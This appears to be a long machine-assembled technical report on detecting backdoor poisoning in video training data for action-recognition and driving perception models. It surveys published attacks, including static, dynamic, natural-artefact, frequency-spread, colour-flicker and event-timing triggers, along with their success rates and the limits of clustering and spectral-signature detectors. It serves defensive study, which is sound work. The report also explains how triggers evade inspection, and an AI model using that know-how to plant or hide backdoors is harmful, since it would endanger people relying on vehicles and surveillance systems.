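# Detecting backdoor poisoning in video training data for perception models

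## What a video backdoor is and where it can be found

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model has learned. When a trigger, which can be a pattern, object or event, appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means getting altered or wrongly labelled examples into someone else's training data. A video backdoor is a backdoor in a model whose inputs are clips, or short runs of frames.

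Cars, surveillance systems and robots use perception models to turn camera footage into a description of the scene, such as the action a person is performing or the path of a pedestrian. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang et al., 2023) gives two examples of what a backdoor could do: a vehicle could misread a moving pedestrian, or a sign-language system could mistake "help" for "fine".

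Research on backdoors began with still images, and video at first seemed harder to attack. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) published what they believed to be the first video backdoor attack in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*. An existing image attack that succeeded 78.2% of the time on a set of tiny pictures succeeded only 1.1% of the time on UCF-101, a standard collection of clips in 101 action classes. A trigger they designed themselves raised the UCF-101 rate to 82.2%. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) also allowed the attacker to change labels. All five image attacks they tried on UCF-101 succeeded on more than 99% of triggered test clips, while accuracy on ordinary clips stayed within half a percentage point of the clean model's 93.95%.

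### One clip on its way into a model

An outsider can tamper with a recording from a car's front camera before any file exists, because anyone can place an object in front of the camera. The next opportunity comes when the recording changes hands. Teams often train on footage they did not shoot, and whoever supplies or stores the file can change its pixels, timing or frame order.

Then someone, often a contractor, has to label the clip. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a study of image models, shows that a dishonest labeller can plant a backdoor without altering any images. The attacker looks for a feature that some training images already share and gives all of those images the same false label. In the paper's simplest example, every picture taken on a cloudy day gets the attacker's label, so the model learns to react to clouds. If the method carries over to video, a filter that inspects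 only pixels will find nothing, because the pixels are genuine.

After labelling, the training software cuts the recording down. Zhao and colleagues gave one model 64 frames per video and another model every fifth frame. Hammoud and colleagues used 32 frames, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the 300 frames in our recording would never reach the model. An outsider rarely controls this step, but it determines how much of an earlier alteration survives.

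The last point of entry is training itself, where the threat model (the list of what the attacker can do and knows) determines whether inspecting the data can reveal the backdoor. Hammoud and colleagues assume a victim who hands both data and model design to an outside trainer. The trainer poisons a copy of the data and returns a finished model, which the victim accepts if it scores well on a private test. The victim's original training set is still clean, so searching it will not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can also edit the weights of a model that the victim later downloads. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), warns that such edits may leave no clear trace in the training data.

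Searching the training set makes sense when the team does its own training and the attacker can only contribute material. Li and colleagues study this case, with an attacker who injects mislabelled clips and does not know the model's architecture. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and has access to the training data, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic. Work on images suggests that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge and access. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) built an attack that leaves labels correct and requires only representative examples of one class.

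### Poisoning and detection in numbers

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 clips, 100 in each of ten classes. An attacker poisons 50 clips to make the model classify clips with the trigger as "clear road", the target class.

In mislabelled poisoning, those 50 clips come from the other nine classes. They show a cyclist or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but they contain the trigger and are labelled "clear road". A reviewer who watches one can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the 50 clips show a clear road. The attacker adds the trigger and keeps the correct label, so the label gives a reviewer no reason to be suspicious. This attack is harder to carry out because the model can learn the class from the ordinary content of the clips without relying on the trigger.

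The team then trains a model, tests it on 200 fresh clips (20 per class), and runs a detector over the training set. The detector flags 135 clips.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned clips among all training clips | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Clean accuracy | Correct answers on ordinary test clips | 180 of 200 = 90% |
| Attack success rate | Triggered test clips from other classes that the model assigns to the target class | 171 of 180 = 95% |
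| Detection rate (true positive rate) | Poisoned training clips that the detector flags | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Clean training clips that the detector flags | 95 of 950 = 10% |

Even with an 80% detection rate, 95 of the 135 flagged clips are clean. If the team deletes all 135, ten poisoned clips remain among 865, a poisoning rate of about 1.2%, which may be enough to implant the backdoor. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of UCF-101, one of the four model architectures they tested learned the backdoor, with an attack success rate of around 80%, while the other three mostly did not. At 5%, the attack success rate exceeded 90% on two of the four.

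Papers calculate poisoning rates from different totals. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of the target class, which in a set of 101 classes is roughly 0.3% of all clips. Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of the whole training set in their main experiments, a far larger share of the data despite the lower percentage. Percentages may also be the wrong measure for very large archives. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data. Applying that number to video would be a guess, but 250 clips in an archive of a million is only 0.025%, so a team should not treat a low percentage alone as evidence of safety.

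Definitions of attack success rate also differ, but less. The definition in the table leaves out test clips that belong to the target class, since a model with no backdoor would give them that label anyway. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues averages over the whole test set, so in our example a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10%.

Backdoors can also target models whose output is more complex than a class label. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) lists earlier attacks on video classification, object detection and video generation, and extends the threat to segmentation, in which a model outlines objects. For detection and segmentation, Abbasi and colleagues count an attack as successful when the intended fault occurs, such as a missing object. Some driving models have no labels in the usual sense. *BadDreamer*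 (2026) attacks models that predict how a driving scene continues from four context frames. In the poisoned examples it shows, the context frames contain the trigger and the continuation comes unaltered from the original recording. A reviewer would have to look for a mismatch between the context frames and the continuation, because these examples contain no false label.

### Three questions a detector can answer

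This report is about detecting which training clips are poisoned, so that a team can clean its data and retrain the model. A team can also check whether a finished model has a backdoor, or whether a new clip from the camera carries a trigger. Those two tasks matter here mainly because their tools can help find poisoned training clips.

Defences that examine the trained model, incoming clips or the training set can give very different results on the same attack. Li and colleagues poisoned UCF-101 with a plain patch stamped on every frame and trained one model on the result. Three tools that examine a finished model all identified the correct target class. A tool that screens incoming clips caught 93.5% of the triggered test clips, with a false alarm rate of 15%. A check of the training set caught none of the poisoned clips and flagged 9.8% of the clean ones. A claim that a defence "detects"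 a patch therefore means little unless it specifies which of the three was examined.

Tools for the other two questions can still narrow the search. If a model-level tool flags "clear road" as the suspect class, the team in our example only has to search the clips with that label instead of all 1,000. Under mislabelled poisoning there are 150 of these, a third of them poisoned, and under clean-label poisoning there are 100, half of them poisoned. The team can also run a screen for incoming clips on the training set, one clip at a time. But the model has already seen the training clips and may have memorised some of them, so error rates that researchers measured on new clips may not apply.

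### What video changes

Neighbouring frames in a video closely resemble each other. A defender can therefore predict each frame fairly well from the one before it and investigate any that differ from the prediction, which isn't possible with a single image. The resemblance also helps an attacker, who can spread a change so thinly over many frames that no single frame looks odd. Li and colleagues designed their trigger this way, so checking frames one by one would find little.

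Hammoud and colleagues point out that sampling may miss a trigger in a single frame and cropping may remove one in the corner of the picture. In the 300-frame recording, a sampler that keeps every fifth frame has a one-in-five chance of including a given frame, and a random window of 32 consecutive frames has roughly a one-in-nine chance. This is not a reliable defense. Li and colleagues put their trigger into 32-frame clips and dropped half the frames before training, and the attack still succeeded on 96.36% of triggered test clips.

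Because clips are sampled at random, the same file can yield a harmless clip on one pass through the training set and a poisoned clip on the next. Checking one set of sampled clips can therefore miss a trigger that appears in a later set, while checking the full recording can flag frames that the model never receives. It makes sense to inspect both when resources allow.

Time also enlarges the space of possible triggers. Some image defences try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that pushes every input into one class. That search covers 150,528 values for a 224 by 224 colour image and about 4.8 million for a 32-frame clip, which Hammoud and colleagues call computationally demanding and hard to solve. A defender can shrink the search by assuming that the pattern is the same in every frame, but it will then miss some triggers. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives an example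 using event cameras, sensors that report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole frames. Its trigger is the timing of those reports, which a pattern held constant in time cannot represent, so the paper adds a search along the time axis.

### What a defender has to work with

The choice of check depends on what the team holds. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only a model, and they name scarce trusted data and limited computing power as the usual constraints. The main families of checks for video have roughly these needs:

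| Check | Raw files | Labels | Trusted clean clips | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering a model's internal features | Yes | Yes | Helpful | Yes |
| Perturbing clips and watching the output | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |
| Reconstructing a trigger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing neighbouring frames | Yes | No | For setting a threshold | No |
| Pooling statistics over many clips | Yes | Helpful | Helpful | No |
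| Checking labels against motion | Yes | Yes | For setting a threshold | No |

The checks in the first three rows need a trained model, which a team cleaning its own data normally has to train on the suspect clips. The team then inspects, removes what looks wrong and trains again. The checks in the other three rows avoid the extra training run, although the last still needs software that estimates motion or tracks objects.

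Even a small number of trusted clips is useful, because a team can run any detector over clips it knows to be clean and count the false alarms. It cannot measure the detection rate in the same way, because it does not know which of its other clips, if any, are poisoned. Published detection rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the poison themselves, and they hold for the triggers those researchers chose.

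### Known incidents

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, knew of no press or research reports of a poisoning attack on autonomous vehicles in the field. They grade threats on four levels, from a weakness shown on an unrelated task to one reported in a vehicle on the road. All but one of the poisoning attacks they list reached only the second level, a demonstration on a relevant task such as recognising traffic signs. The exception, an attack on lane detection, reached the third level because researchers tried it on a small testbed vehicle.

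Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases, none of which involves driving or robot video. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network, and a research study on dosing the drug warfarin. For *Data poisoning*, the security vendor Vectra AI checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how often poisoning happens. The campaign described in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* openly seeks to poison training data, but it aims to make chatbots useless rather than to plant a rule that stays hidden.

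How much reassurance this offers is debatable. A backdoor triggered on a public road would look like an ordinary perception error, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that people generally assume the known failures of vehicle vision systems are benign. That assumption is probably right, but to confirm it in a given case, an investigator would have to go back to the clips used to train the model.

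## The kinds of trigger and the traces they leave in time

The type of trigger determines what an investigator should look for in the training clips. One way to sort triggers is by how they change a single pixel over the course of a clip. In an ordinary recording, the pixel's brightness drifts a little and jumps when an edge passes over it. If an attacker stamps a white patch on every frame, a pixel under the patch stays white throughout. If the patch moves to a new place in each frame, the pixel flashes white and then returns to normal. If the attacker freezes the video, the pixel repeats its previous value. Other triggers add a ripple too faint to notice in any single frame, or make the colour values of all the pixels rise and fall together.

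These are all digital triggers, which an attacker adds to a video file after it is recorded. An attacker can also use a real object as a trigger, which leaves different traces because the object is part of the scene.

### Why the early results seemed to conflict

Zhao and colleagues found that image attacks on UCF-101 succeeded 1.1% of the time. Hammoud and colleagues reported a success rate above 99% for image attacks on the same dataset, but they tested a different kind of poisoning.

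Zhao and colleagues used clean-label poisoning to test an existing image attack on several datasets and see what made it fail. They poisoned 30% of the target class each time. On tiny images, the attack's success rate fell from 78.2% with ten classes to 43.7% with a hundred. With ten classes, it was 25.2% on larger images and 47.2% on UCF-101 video clips. On UCF-101, the rate collapsed only when they used all 101 classes.

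The attack did better on ten classes of video than on ten classes of still pictures with the same frame size, although the networks differed, so video alone does not explain the 1.1% result. The main change between the 47.2% and 1.1% results was the addition of 91 clean classes, which cut the poisoned share of the training set from about 3% to 0.3%.

Their own trigger was a small patch computed from a model trained on clean data, so that it pushed clips towards the target class even before any poisoning. This patch alone gave a success rate of 61.1% on UCF-101. Adding faint noise that disguised the clip's ordinary content raised the rate to 82.2%. On the same dataset, an arbitrary fixed patch never worked, and a random pattern that changed between frames reached 2.2% at best. Across ten target classes, the full attack's success rate ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%.

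Hammoud and colleagues used mislabelled poisoning, which puts much more pressure on the model to learn the trigger. If a clip of someone cycling is labelled "archery", nothing in the ordinary content supports that label, so the trigger is the easiest way to fit it.

The amount of poisoned data also differs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the target class held 71 clean clips and 30 poisoned ones. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set, or roughly a thousand clips for UCF-101. The attacker in Hammoud and colleagues' paper also trains the model, and so knows exactly how the software will sample and crop each video. The two papers are better read as measurements of different attacks than as a disagreement about video.

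A count of labels alone would reveal mislabelled poisoning at this rate. Each UCF-101 class holds about 1% of the clips, so moving 10% of all clips into one class gives it about ten poisoned clips for every genuine one. Hammoud and colleagues assume the victim never sees the poisoned set, but a team that trains on its own data could count the labels in seconds.

Clean-label poisoning doesn't change the label counts, but it seems to need some clean examples in the target class. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 60% of the time when they poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class, and almost never when they poisoned all of it. They suspect that without clean examples the model learns little about the class's original features, which their trigger imitates. If other clean-label attacks have the same limit, a defender can expect to find clean clips of the same class to compare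 with the poisoned ones.

### Image triggers repeated across frames

Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned I3D, a network that analyses space and time together, on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds. HMDB-51 contains clips of human actions in 51 classes, and the actions in Kinetics-Sounds can be recognised from the soundtrack. They took five triggers from image research: a patch, a picture blended faintly over the frame, a striped pattern, a slight warp, and a change to the fine texture. They tested each trigger in a static form, identical in every frame, and a dynamic form, which differed between frames.

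The static blend was the weakest trigger outside UCF-101, with a success rate of 86.73% on HMDB-51. Every other static trigger exceeded 97% on both HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds. The dynamic versions exceeded 95% in all fifteen combinations of trigger and dataset. Making a trigger dynamic raised attack success in eleven of the fifteen, usually by less than a percentage point, and raised clean accuracy in only five, despite the paper's claim that it almost always improves both.

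The choice between a static and a dynamic trigger, then, makes little difference to the attacker's success, but it should matter a great deal for detection. A static patch is hardest to notice when the scene is still, because the rest of the picture doesn't change either. When the camera moves, the patch stays in place while the picture behind it shifts. Logos and burnt-in timestamps do the same, so a stationary pattern is suspicious only if it is confined to certain clips or to one label. A dynamic patch breaks the continuity of the video because it appears and disappears without any cause in the scene. Switching from a static to a dynamic trigger may therefore make the poison easier to find by comparing neighbouring frames.

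A trigger that is easy to see in colour frames may have only a weak effect on measured motion. Zhao and colleagues trained one network on colour frames and another on optical flow, an estimate of how far each image point moves between two frames. They added the trigger patch before computing the flow. The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the colour network, 15.2% on the flow network, and 54.7% when the two networks' outputs were averaged. Their explanation is that they designed the pattern for colour and it did not transfer well to flow. These results are evidence about what a model learns from flow, so a detector that looks directly for odd flow could do better or worse than they suggest.

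A trigger does not have to fill the clip, either. In further experiments Hammoud and colleagues put static triggers into only some of the 32 frames, using the same number of frames in training and testing. These are the success rates on UCF-101:

| Static trigger | 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.62% | 99.58% | 99.68% |
| Blended picture | 65.15% | 96.25% | 98.57% |
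| Stripes | 95.27% | 99.58% | 99.95% |
| Warp | 69.84% | 94.90% | 98.36% |
| Fine texture | 3.52% | 3.75% | 95.00% |

The patch and the stripes needed just one frame. The fine-texture trigger, one of the hardest to see, failed until it covered half the clip, and even that was not enough on Kinetics-Sounds. A trigger that is faint in each frame may therefore need many frames to work, which would help the defender. This is only a tendency, since dynamic fine texture reached 96.33% on UCF-101 with only eight frames. *BadDreamer* makes a similar comparison for driving scenes, with the trigger in all four context frames or only in the last two.

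Image triggers are still a standard comparison as attacks spread to other video tasks. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* applies four of them to video frames as baselines, including a patch, a blend and a warp.

### Ordinary recording faults

Hammoud and colleagues also tried three natural-artefact triggers, which are common video faults. On UCF-101, frame lag succeeded on 97.20% of triggered test clips, compression corruption on 99.87% and motion blur on 99.92%. The rates on HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds were all above 97%. The triggers also succeeded at least 97.96% of the time on two other networks, SlowFast and TSM. TSM is built on a network for still images, so the attack does not seem to require a model that processes space and time jointly from the start.

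The faults were brief, with corruption and blur affecting five frames and lag affecting two or three. Software can find them fairly easily. A lagging video contains frames that almost exactly match their neighbours, motion blur briefly removes fine detail, and compression damage tends to produce blocks with hard edges.

Finding the fault proves very little, because cameras drop frames, lenses shake, and wireless links corrupt files every day. The association between the fault and a label distinguishes a poisoned set. If 3% of all clips in an archive contained a lag, but 30% of the clips labelled "clear road" did, that would deserve an investigation, although the explanation might be innocent, such as one faulty camera that only filmed an empty motorway.

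An accidental association can also do harm. A model that has learned to treat lag as evidence of a clear road will make the same mistake whether an attacker or a loose cable causes the lag. A team therefore has a reason to fix the imbalance even if it never finds the source.

### Faint patterns spread over many frames

Li and colleagues criticised earlier video attacks for treating each frame as a separate image. Their time-distributed trigger is a relation between frames and relies on a basic property of frequency analysis.

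Take the brightness of one pixel in each of 32 frames and call it x(t), where t is the frame number. It is possible to write these 32 numbers as a sum of 32 fixed waves, each with its own weight:

x(t) = r₁w₁(t) + r₂w₂(t) + … + r₃₂w₃₂(t)

The slow waves describe gradual changes in brightness and the fast ones describe flicker. If someone now raises one weight, say r₅, by a small amount δ, the pixel becomes

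x′(t) = x(t) + δw₅(t)

A wave runs through the whole clip, so it changes every frame except those where it crosses zero. If each wave is scaled so that its squared values add up to one, the total squared change is δ², and each frame receives about 1/32 of it on average. Li and colleagues also use waves across the height and width of the picture, which spread the change over the frame in the same way. The result is many tiny alterations that form a pattern only when viewed together.

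They measured visibility with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Even in the part of the frame it changed most, their trigger scored 0.97, compared with 0.17 for a plain white patch.

Four networks (SlowFast, Res(2+1)D, S3D and I3D) were trained on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and a set of Greek sign-language clips, with 20% of the training samples manipulated and mislabelled. The attack success rate exceeded 95% in ten of the twelve combinations of network and dataset. The exceptions were S3D and I3D on HMDB-51, at 90.4% and 85.0%. The attack also succeeded 97.8% of the time on UCF-101 against a fifth network, TimeSformer, which uses the transformer design also found in language models.

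Clean accuracy usually fell by less than five points, but Res(2+1)D dropped from 77.4% to 69.9% on UCF-101 and I3D from 66.6% to 59.0% on HMDB-51. A team with a trusted reference model would probably notice a loss of that size, but one that has only ever trained on the poisoned set has no baseline for comparison.

The 20% rate would show up in a count of labels even more clearly than Hammoud and colleagues' 10%. Lower rates are more worrying. Poisoning 1% of UCF-101 only doubles the size of the target class, which could pass for ordinary imbalance in a less balanced dataset. Res(2+1)D was the only network that learned the backdoor at that rate, and SlowFast also learned it at 5%. Li and colleagues believe that Res(2+1)D learned the backdoor before the normal task.

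The backdoor responds to a wider range of frequencies than the trigger's design suggests. Li and colleagues varied the trigger's frequencies in the test clips without retraining the models. Lower frequencies than those used in training still activated the backdoor in all four UCF-101 models. Success declined at higher frequencies, sharply for SlowFast and much less for Res(2+1)D. The researchers call this effect "collateral damage" and attribute it to operations such as clipping. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so clipping cuts off anything outside that range, which distorts the added wave and creates small changes at other frequencies. The model may learn these changes along with the intended pattern.

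That could help a defender, because a search would not have to match the attacker's exact frequencies. Li and colleagues do not settle the question, but they suspect the effect influences how well hidden the attack is.

The frequency numbers in the paper are higher than the number of frames in its clips, so a reader cannot tell how quickly the trigger pattern varies over time. Tuning a detector to this attack would require examining the code. The paper also describes a version built from wavelets, which are short wave fragments. By the paper's definition, each fragment covers only two neighbouring frames, so the alteration stays in the part of the clip where the attacker puts it. This version still succeeded at least 97.3% of the time on both UCF-101 and HMDB-51. A detector designed only for patterns that run from the first frame to the last could miss it.

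### Colour changes over the whole frame

Some triggers change the whole picture rather than one part of it. In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) attacked the part of a face-recognition system that decides whether a live person or a recording is in front of the camera. Their trigger makes the blue component of the video rise and fall regularly from frame to frame. They chose blue because human eyes are less sensitive to it than to red or green.

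An earlier attack of this kind varied overall brightness. As Guo and colleagues describe it, that attack relied on false labels. With correct labels, it required the attacker to poison more than half of the live clips and to use a very visible flicker. The blue trigger works with correct labels, but only under certain conditions. When Guo and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen live clips, the success rate stayed below 7% at the training strength, even with half of the class poisoned. They then chose the clips that a stand-in model had found hardest to recognise as live:

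| Share of live clips poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.18% |
| 20% | 16.63% |
| 30% | 52.37% |
| 40% | 74.75% |
| 50% | 92.83% |

These are large shares of one class. Poisoning 30% of the 410 live videos means altering 123 of about 1,600 training videos, or nearly 8%. The result also depends on the network. The first model analysed each frame separately before combining the results, and when Guo and colleagues replaced it with I3D, the rate at 30% poisoning rose from 52.37% to 92.10%.

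If an attacker prefers borderline clips, those are a sensible place to start a manual review. The trigger may also be fainter in the training set than when it later appears in front of the camera. Guo and colleagues kept the colour change faint during training and found that a stronger one at test time raised attack success from 52.37% to 79.18% in the 30% case. A detector tuned on obvious examples may therefore miss the poisoned training clips.

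Averaging the blue values in each frame reduces a 50-frame video to 50 numbers, and the trigger appears as a regular oscillation in them. Cropping or rotating the picture does little to remove it. Artificial light can also flicker, but a lamp would rarely affect blue alone.

The tested oscillation was fast, with colour changing from one frame to the next. A slow drift in colour would leave much smaller differences between neighbouring frames, and it could look like changing daylight or a camera adjusting its white balance. The results for fast flicker are weak evidence of whether a slow drift would plant a backdoor as reliably. Detecting a slow drift would probably require comparing how colour changes over time across many clips, since the change in a single clip would look harmless.

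### Changes in timing alone

The most extreme case is the event-camera trigger in *Temporal Poisoning*, a clean-label attack that changes only when events occur. Suppose a pixel records 1, 0, 2 and 1 events in four successive intervals. Moving them all into the second interval gives 0, 4, 0 and 0. Both sequences add up to 4, so summing the events over time produces identical images from the clean and poisoned recordings.

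The experiments confirmed that, for every sample, the clean and triggered recordings were identical after summation. The individual time steps looked very different, with similarity scores between 0.20 and 0.26 on a dataset of handwritten digits. No image analysis can recover the trigger from the summed picture, because summing removes the information, but counting the events in each time step exposes the change.

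The attacked models were spiking neural networks, whose units accumulate input and fire once they reach a threshold, so it matters whether events arrive close together or far apart. The study tested three ways of retiming a recording on three datasets and two network designs. In five of the six combinations, at least one method had a 100% success rate, and in the sixth the best result was 84%. Packing events into a short burst or moving them towards the start often worked. Shifting the whole recording by a constant amount mostly failed, with a success rate of at most 22%, presumably because it barely changed the spacing between events.

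On the handwritten digits, poisoning 59 recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set, was enough for a 100% attack success rate. On a gesture dataset with only 97 recordings in the target class, the attack never reached 100% on one of the two network designs at any amount of poisoning the study tried. Poisoning also reduced some models' accuracy on clean data. One gesture model's clean accuracy fell from 93% to around 70% or slightly below, which should make a team suspicious even without a detector.

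Reordering the frames of an ordinary video clip also leaves their average unchanged, so a tool that averages the clip into one picture cannot detect the reordering. Frames in the wrong order usually make objects jump, which gives the defender some extra help. The event-camera results do not show whether a model would learn a backdoor from reordered video frames.

### Matching traces to checks

The pairings below are based only on the traces the triggers leave. A check that could in principle reveal a trigger may still fail, as clustering did with the plain patch in Li and colleagues' experiment.

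| Trigger | Trace over time | Check that could in principle reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Static patch, blend or warp | The same alteration in the same place, even when the scene moves | Comparing neighbouring frames during motion; pooling many clips to find a shared overlay |
| Dynamic trigger | A pattern that changes between frames with no movement in the scene to explain it | Comparing neighbouring frames |
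| Natural-artefact trigger | Repeated, blurred or damaged frames that occur more often under one label | Comparing neighbouring frames to find the fault; pooling by label to judge whether it matters |
| Time-distributed trigger | A faint ripple, with similar frequencies in many clips | Pooling frequency statistics over many clips |
| Whole-frame colour change | A rise and fall in the average colour of each frame | Comparing neighbouring frame averages for fast flicker; pooling colour curves for slow drift |
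| Change in event timing | A normal total with an unusual distribution over time | Counting events per time step and comparing the counts with clean recordings |
| Any of these with a false label | Content that does not match the label, and possibly an oversized class | Checking labels against motion; counting clips per label |

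## Clustering features and watching how clips are learned

A network turns each clip into a list of numbers, called features or activations, before it chooses a label. A trigger that changes the label must change some of the features first, because the network computes the label from them. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two detectors from image research, look for that change in the features of training clips. Other methods record how the network learns each clip or alter the training.

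### Splitting a class into two groups

Activation clustering checks one class at a time. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 150 carry the label "clear road" under mislabelled poisoning, and 50 of those are poisoned. The team trains a model on all 1,000 clips, runs the 150 through it and saves the features from the layer just before the output. A network can produce thousands of features per clip, so the team compresses them to a few numbers (Li and colleagues used ten). The k-means algorithm then sorts the clips into two groups, placing each clip in the group whose average is nearest.

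K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the team has to judge whether the split is real. The usual measure is the silhouette score. For one clip, let a be its average distance to the other clips in its own group, and b its average distance to the clips in the other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the clip clearly belongs to its group, and a score near 0 means it could belong to either. Li and colleagues treated the smaller group as poisoned if the score for the whole split exceeded 0.1, the threshold suggested in the original image research. This threshold is low, since a clip scores 0.1 when members of its own group are on average only 10% closer to it than members of the other group.

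The method assumes that poisoned clips form a separate group and that this group is the smaller one. The first assumption can mislead a team even when the data is clean. If a "clear road" class contains 120 daytime clips and 30 night clips, k-means may separate day from night, and the team will then delete the night clips as poisoned.

The second assumption fails easily under mislabelled poisoning. If a dataset has 101 classes of equal size, as UCF-101 roughly does, and the attacker moves 1% of every other class into the target class, the target class will hold as many poisoned clips as genuine ones. Above 1%, a rule that flags the smaller group will flag the genuine clips, even if k-means separates the two groups perfectly.

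### Scoring clips along one direction

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, score each clip instead of assigning it to a group. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) explains that the method treats the data as a mixture of clean and poisoned examples whose features differ enough to stand out along a dominant direction.

The team again trains on the suspect set and collects the features of every clip in a class. Let fᵢ be the features of clip i and m the average over the class. Subtracting m from each clip leaves only the differences between clips. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds v, the direction in which those differences are largest. The score of clip i is

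τᵢ = ((fᵢ − m) · v)²

The product measures how far the clip lies from the average along v, and squaring it gives clips at the same distance on either side the same score. The team removes the clips with the highest scores and retrains.

In an example with ten clips and two features per clip, four clean clips have the features (1, 1), four clean clips have (1, −1), and two poisoned clips have (6, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the clips vary most along the first feature. A clip's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction, which is 1² = 1 for each clean clip and 4² = 16 for each poisoned clip. With eight poisoned clips and two clean ones, the clean clips would score 16 instead, so this method also fails when most clips are poisoned.

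The scores have no natural cut-off, so the team has to guess how many clips to remove. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), a study of poisoned programming data, shows that the right number can vary widely between attacks. For all but one of its attacks, discarding the top 2% of the training set removed more than half of the poisoned samples. For the remaining attack, the defender had to discard 60% of the training set to remove 80% of the poisoned samples.

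### Spectral signatures on video

Zhao and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their own clean-label attack, using UCF-101 and the I3D network. They tested the full attack and then each of its two parts alone, the trigger patch and the disguising noise, altering 30 of the 101 clips in the target class each time.

| Added to the 30 clips | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed |
|---|---|---|
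| Trigger and noise | 28 of 30 | 2 of 71 |
| Trigger only | 29 of 30 | 1 of 71 |
| Noise only | 12 of 30 | 18 of 71 |

These are the best detection rates in the three video studies that tested a training-set detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their trigger pushed the poisoned clips far from the clean ones in the network's features. Noise alone did not, and in that case the detector found 12 clips, only slightly more than the nine or so that a random choice of 30 would catch. Missing these clips matters less because they contain no trigger.

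The test favored the defender in two ways. In every row, the tool removed exactly 30 clips, the true number of poisoned ones. Removing 10 would have left at least 20 poisoned clips in place, and removing 60 would have deleted at least 30 clean ones. Zhao and colleagues also searched only the target class. A team that did not know the target would have to remove 30 clips from every class, which would delete about 3,000 clean clips, or nearly a third of the data, from the other hundred classes.

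Zhao and colleagues did not report an attack success rate after retraining on the cleaned set, so it is also unclear whether the two leftover clips could still plant the backdoor. Those two make up less than 3% of the clips left in the class, and the attack had succeeded more than 60% of the time only when at least 20% of the class was poisoned. The paper does mention a 68.1% success rate with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, but this can't be right as printed, since 0.001% of UCF-101's 13,320 clips is less than one clip.

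### Activation clustering on video

Hammoud et al. and Li et al. both ran activation clustering on poisoned UCF-101 clips. A dash means the study reported no result for that trigger.

| Trigger | Hammoud: detection rate | Hammoud: false alarm rate | Li: detection rate | Li: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 33.77% | 14.25% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Blended picture | – | – | 0% | 7.8% |
| Stripes | 34.21% | 15.17% | 34.9% | 11.6% |
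| Warp | – | – | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Fine texture | 34.12% | 13.00% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Frame lag | 0% | 13.08% | – | – |
| Motion blur | 0% | 12.82% | – | – |
| Time-distributed | – | – | 0% | 9.0% |

Li and colleagues' clustering test caught 0% of the clips with the time-distributed trigger, but it also missed every clip with a plain white square in the corner, a trigger that has no temporal pattern. Something other than spreading the trigger over time must therefore explain at least part of the failure.

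The amount of poison is a likely cause. Li and colleagues moved 20% of each of the other hundred classes into the target class, which gave it about 20 poisoned clips for every genuine one. They then flagged the smaller group as poisoned, so a perfect split would have flagged only genuine clips and produced a detection rate of 0%.

The actual split was not perfect either. Li and colleagues ran the check only on the target class, which holds about 1% of the clean clips, so the 9% false alarm rate presumably refers to the clean clips in that class. If so, the flagged group for the time-distributed trigger consisted of a few genuine clips, and the other group contained all of the poison and about nine-tenths of the genuine clips. Flagging the larger group would have caught all of the poison but deleted almost the whole class. A simple count of labels would work better for the team here.

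Hammoud and colleagues had a milder form of the same imbalance, with about ten poisoned clips for each genuine one. They compared the two groups with features from clean test clips, so they did not have to rely on group size. That may be why they caught a third of the patched clips while Li and colleagues caught none, but the studies also used different networks and ways of compressing the features.

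Neither explanation accounts for the results with frame lag and motion blur, the triggers that are easiest to mistake for ordinary recording faults. Both worked as triggers, so the network had clearly learned to recognise them, yet clustering found none of the clips poisoned with them. Perhaps these faults change the features too little to move a clip outside the normal spread of its class.

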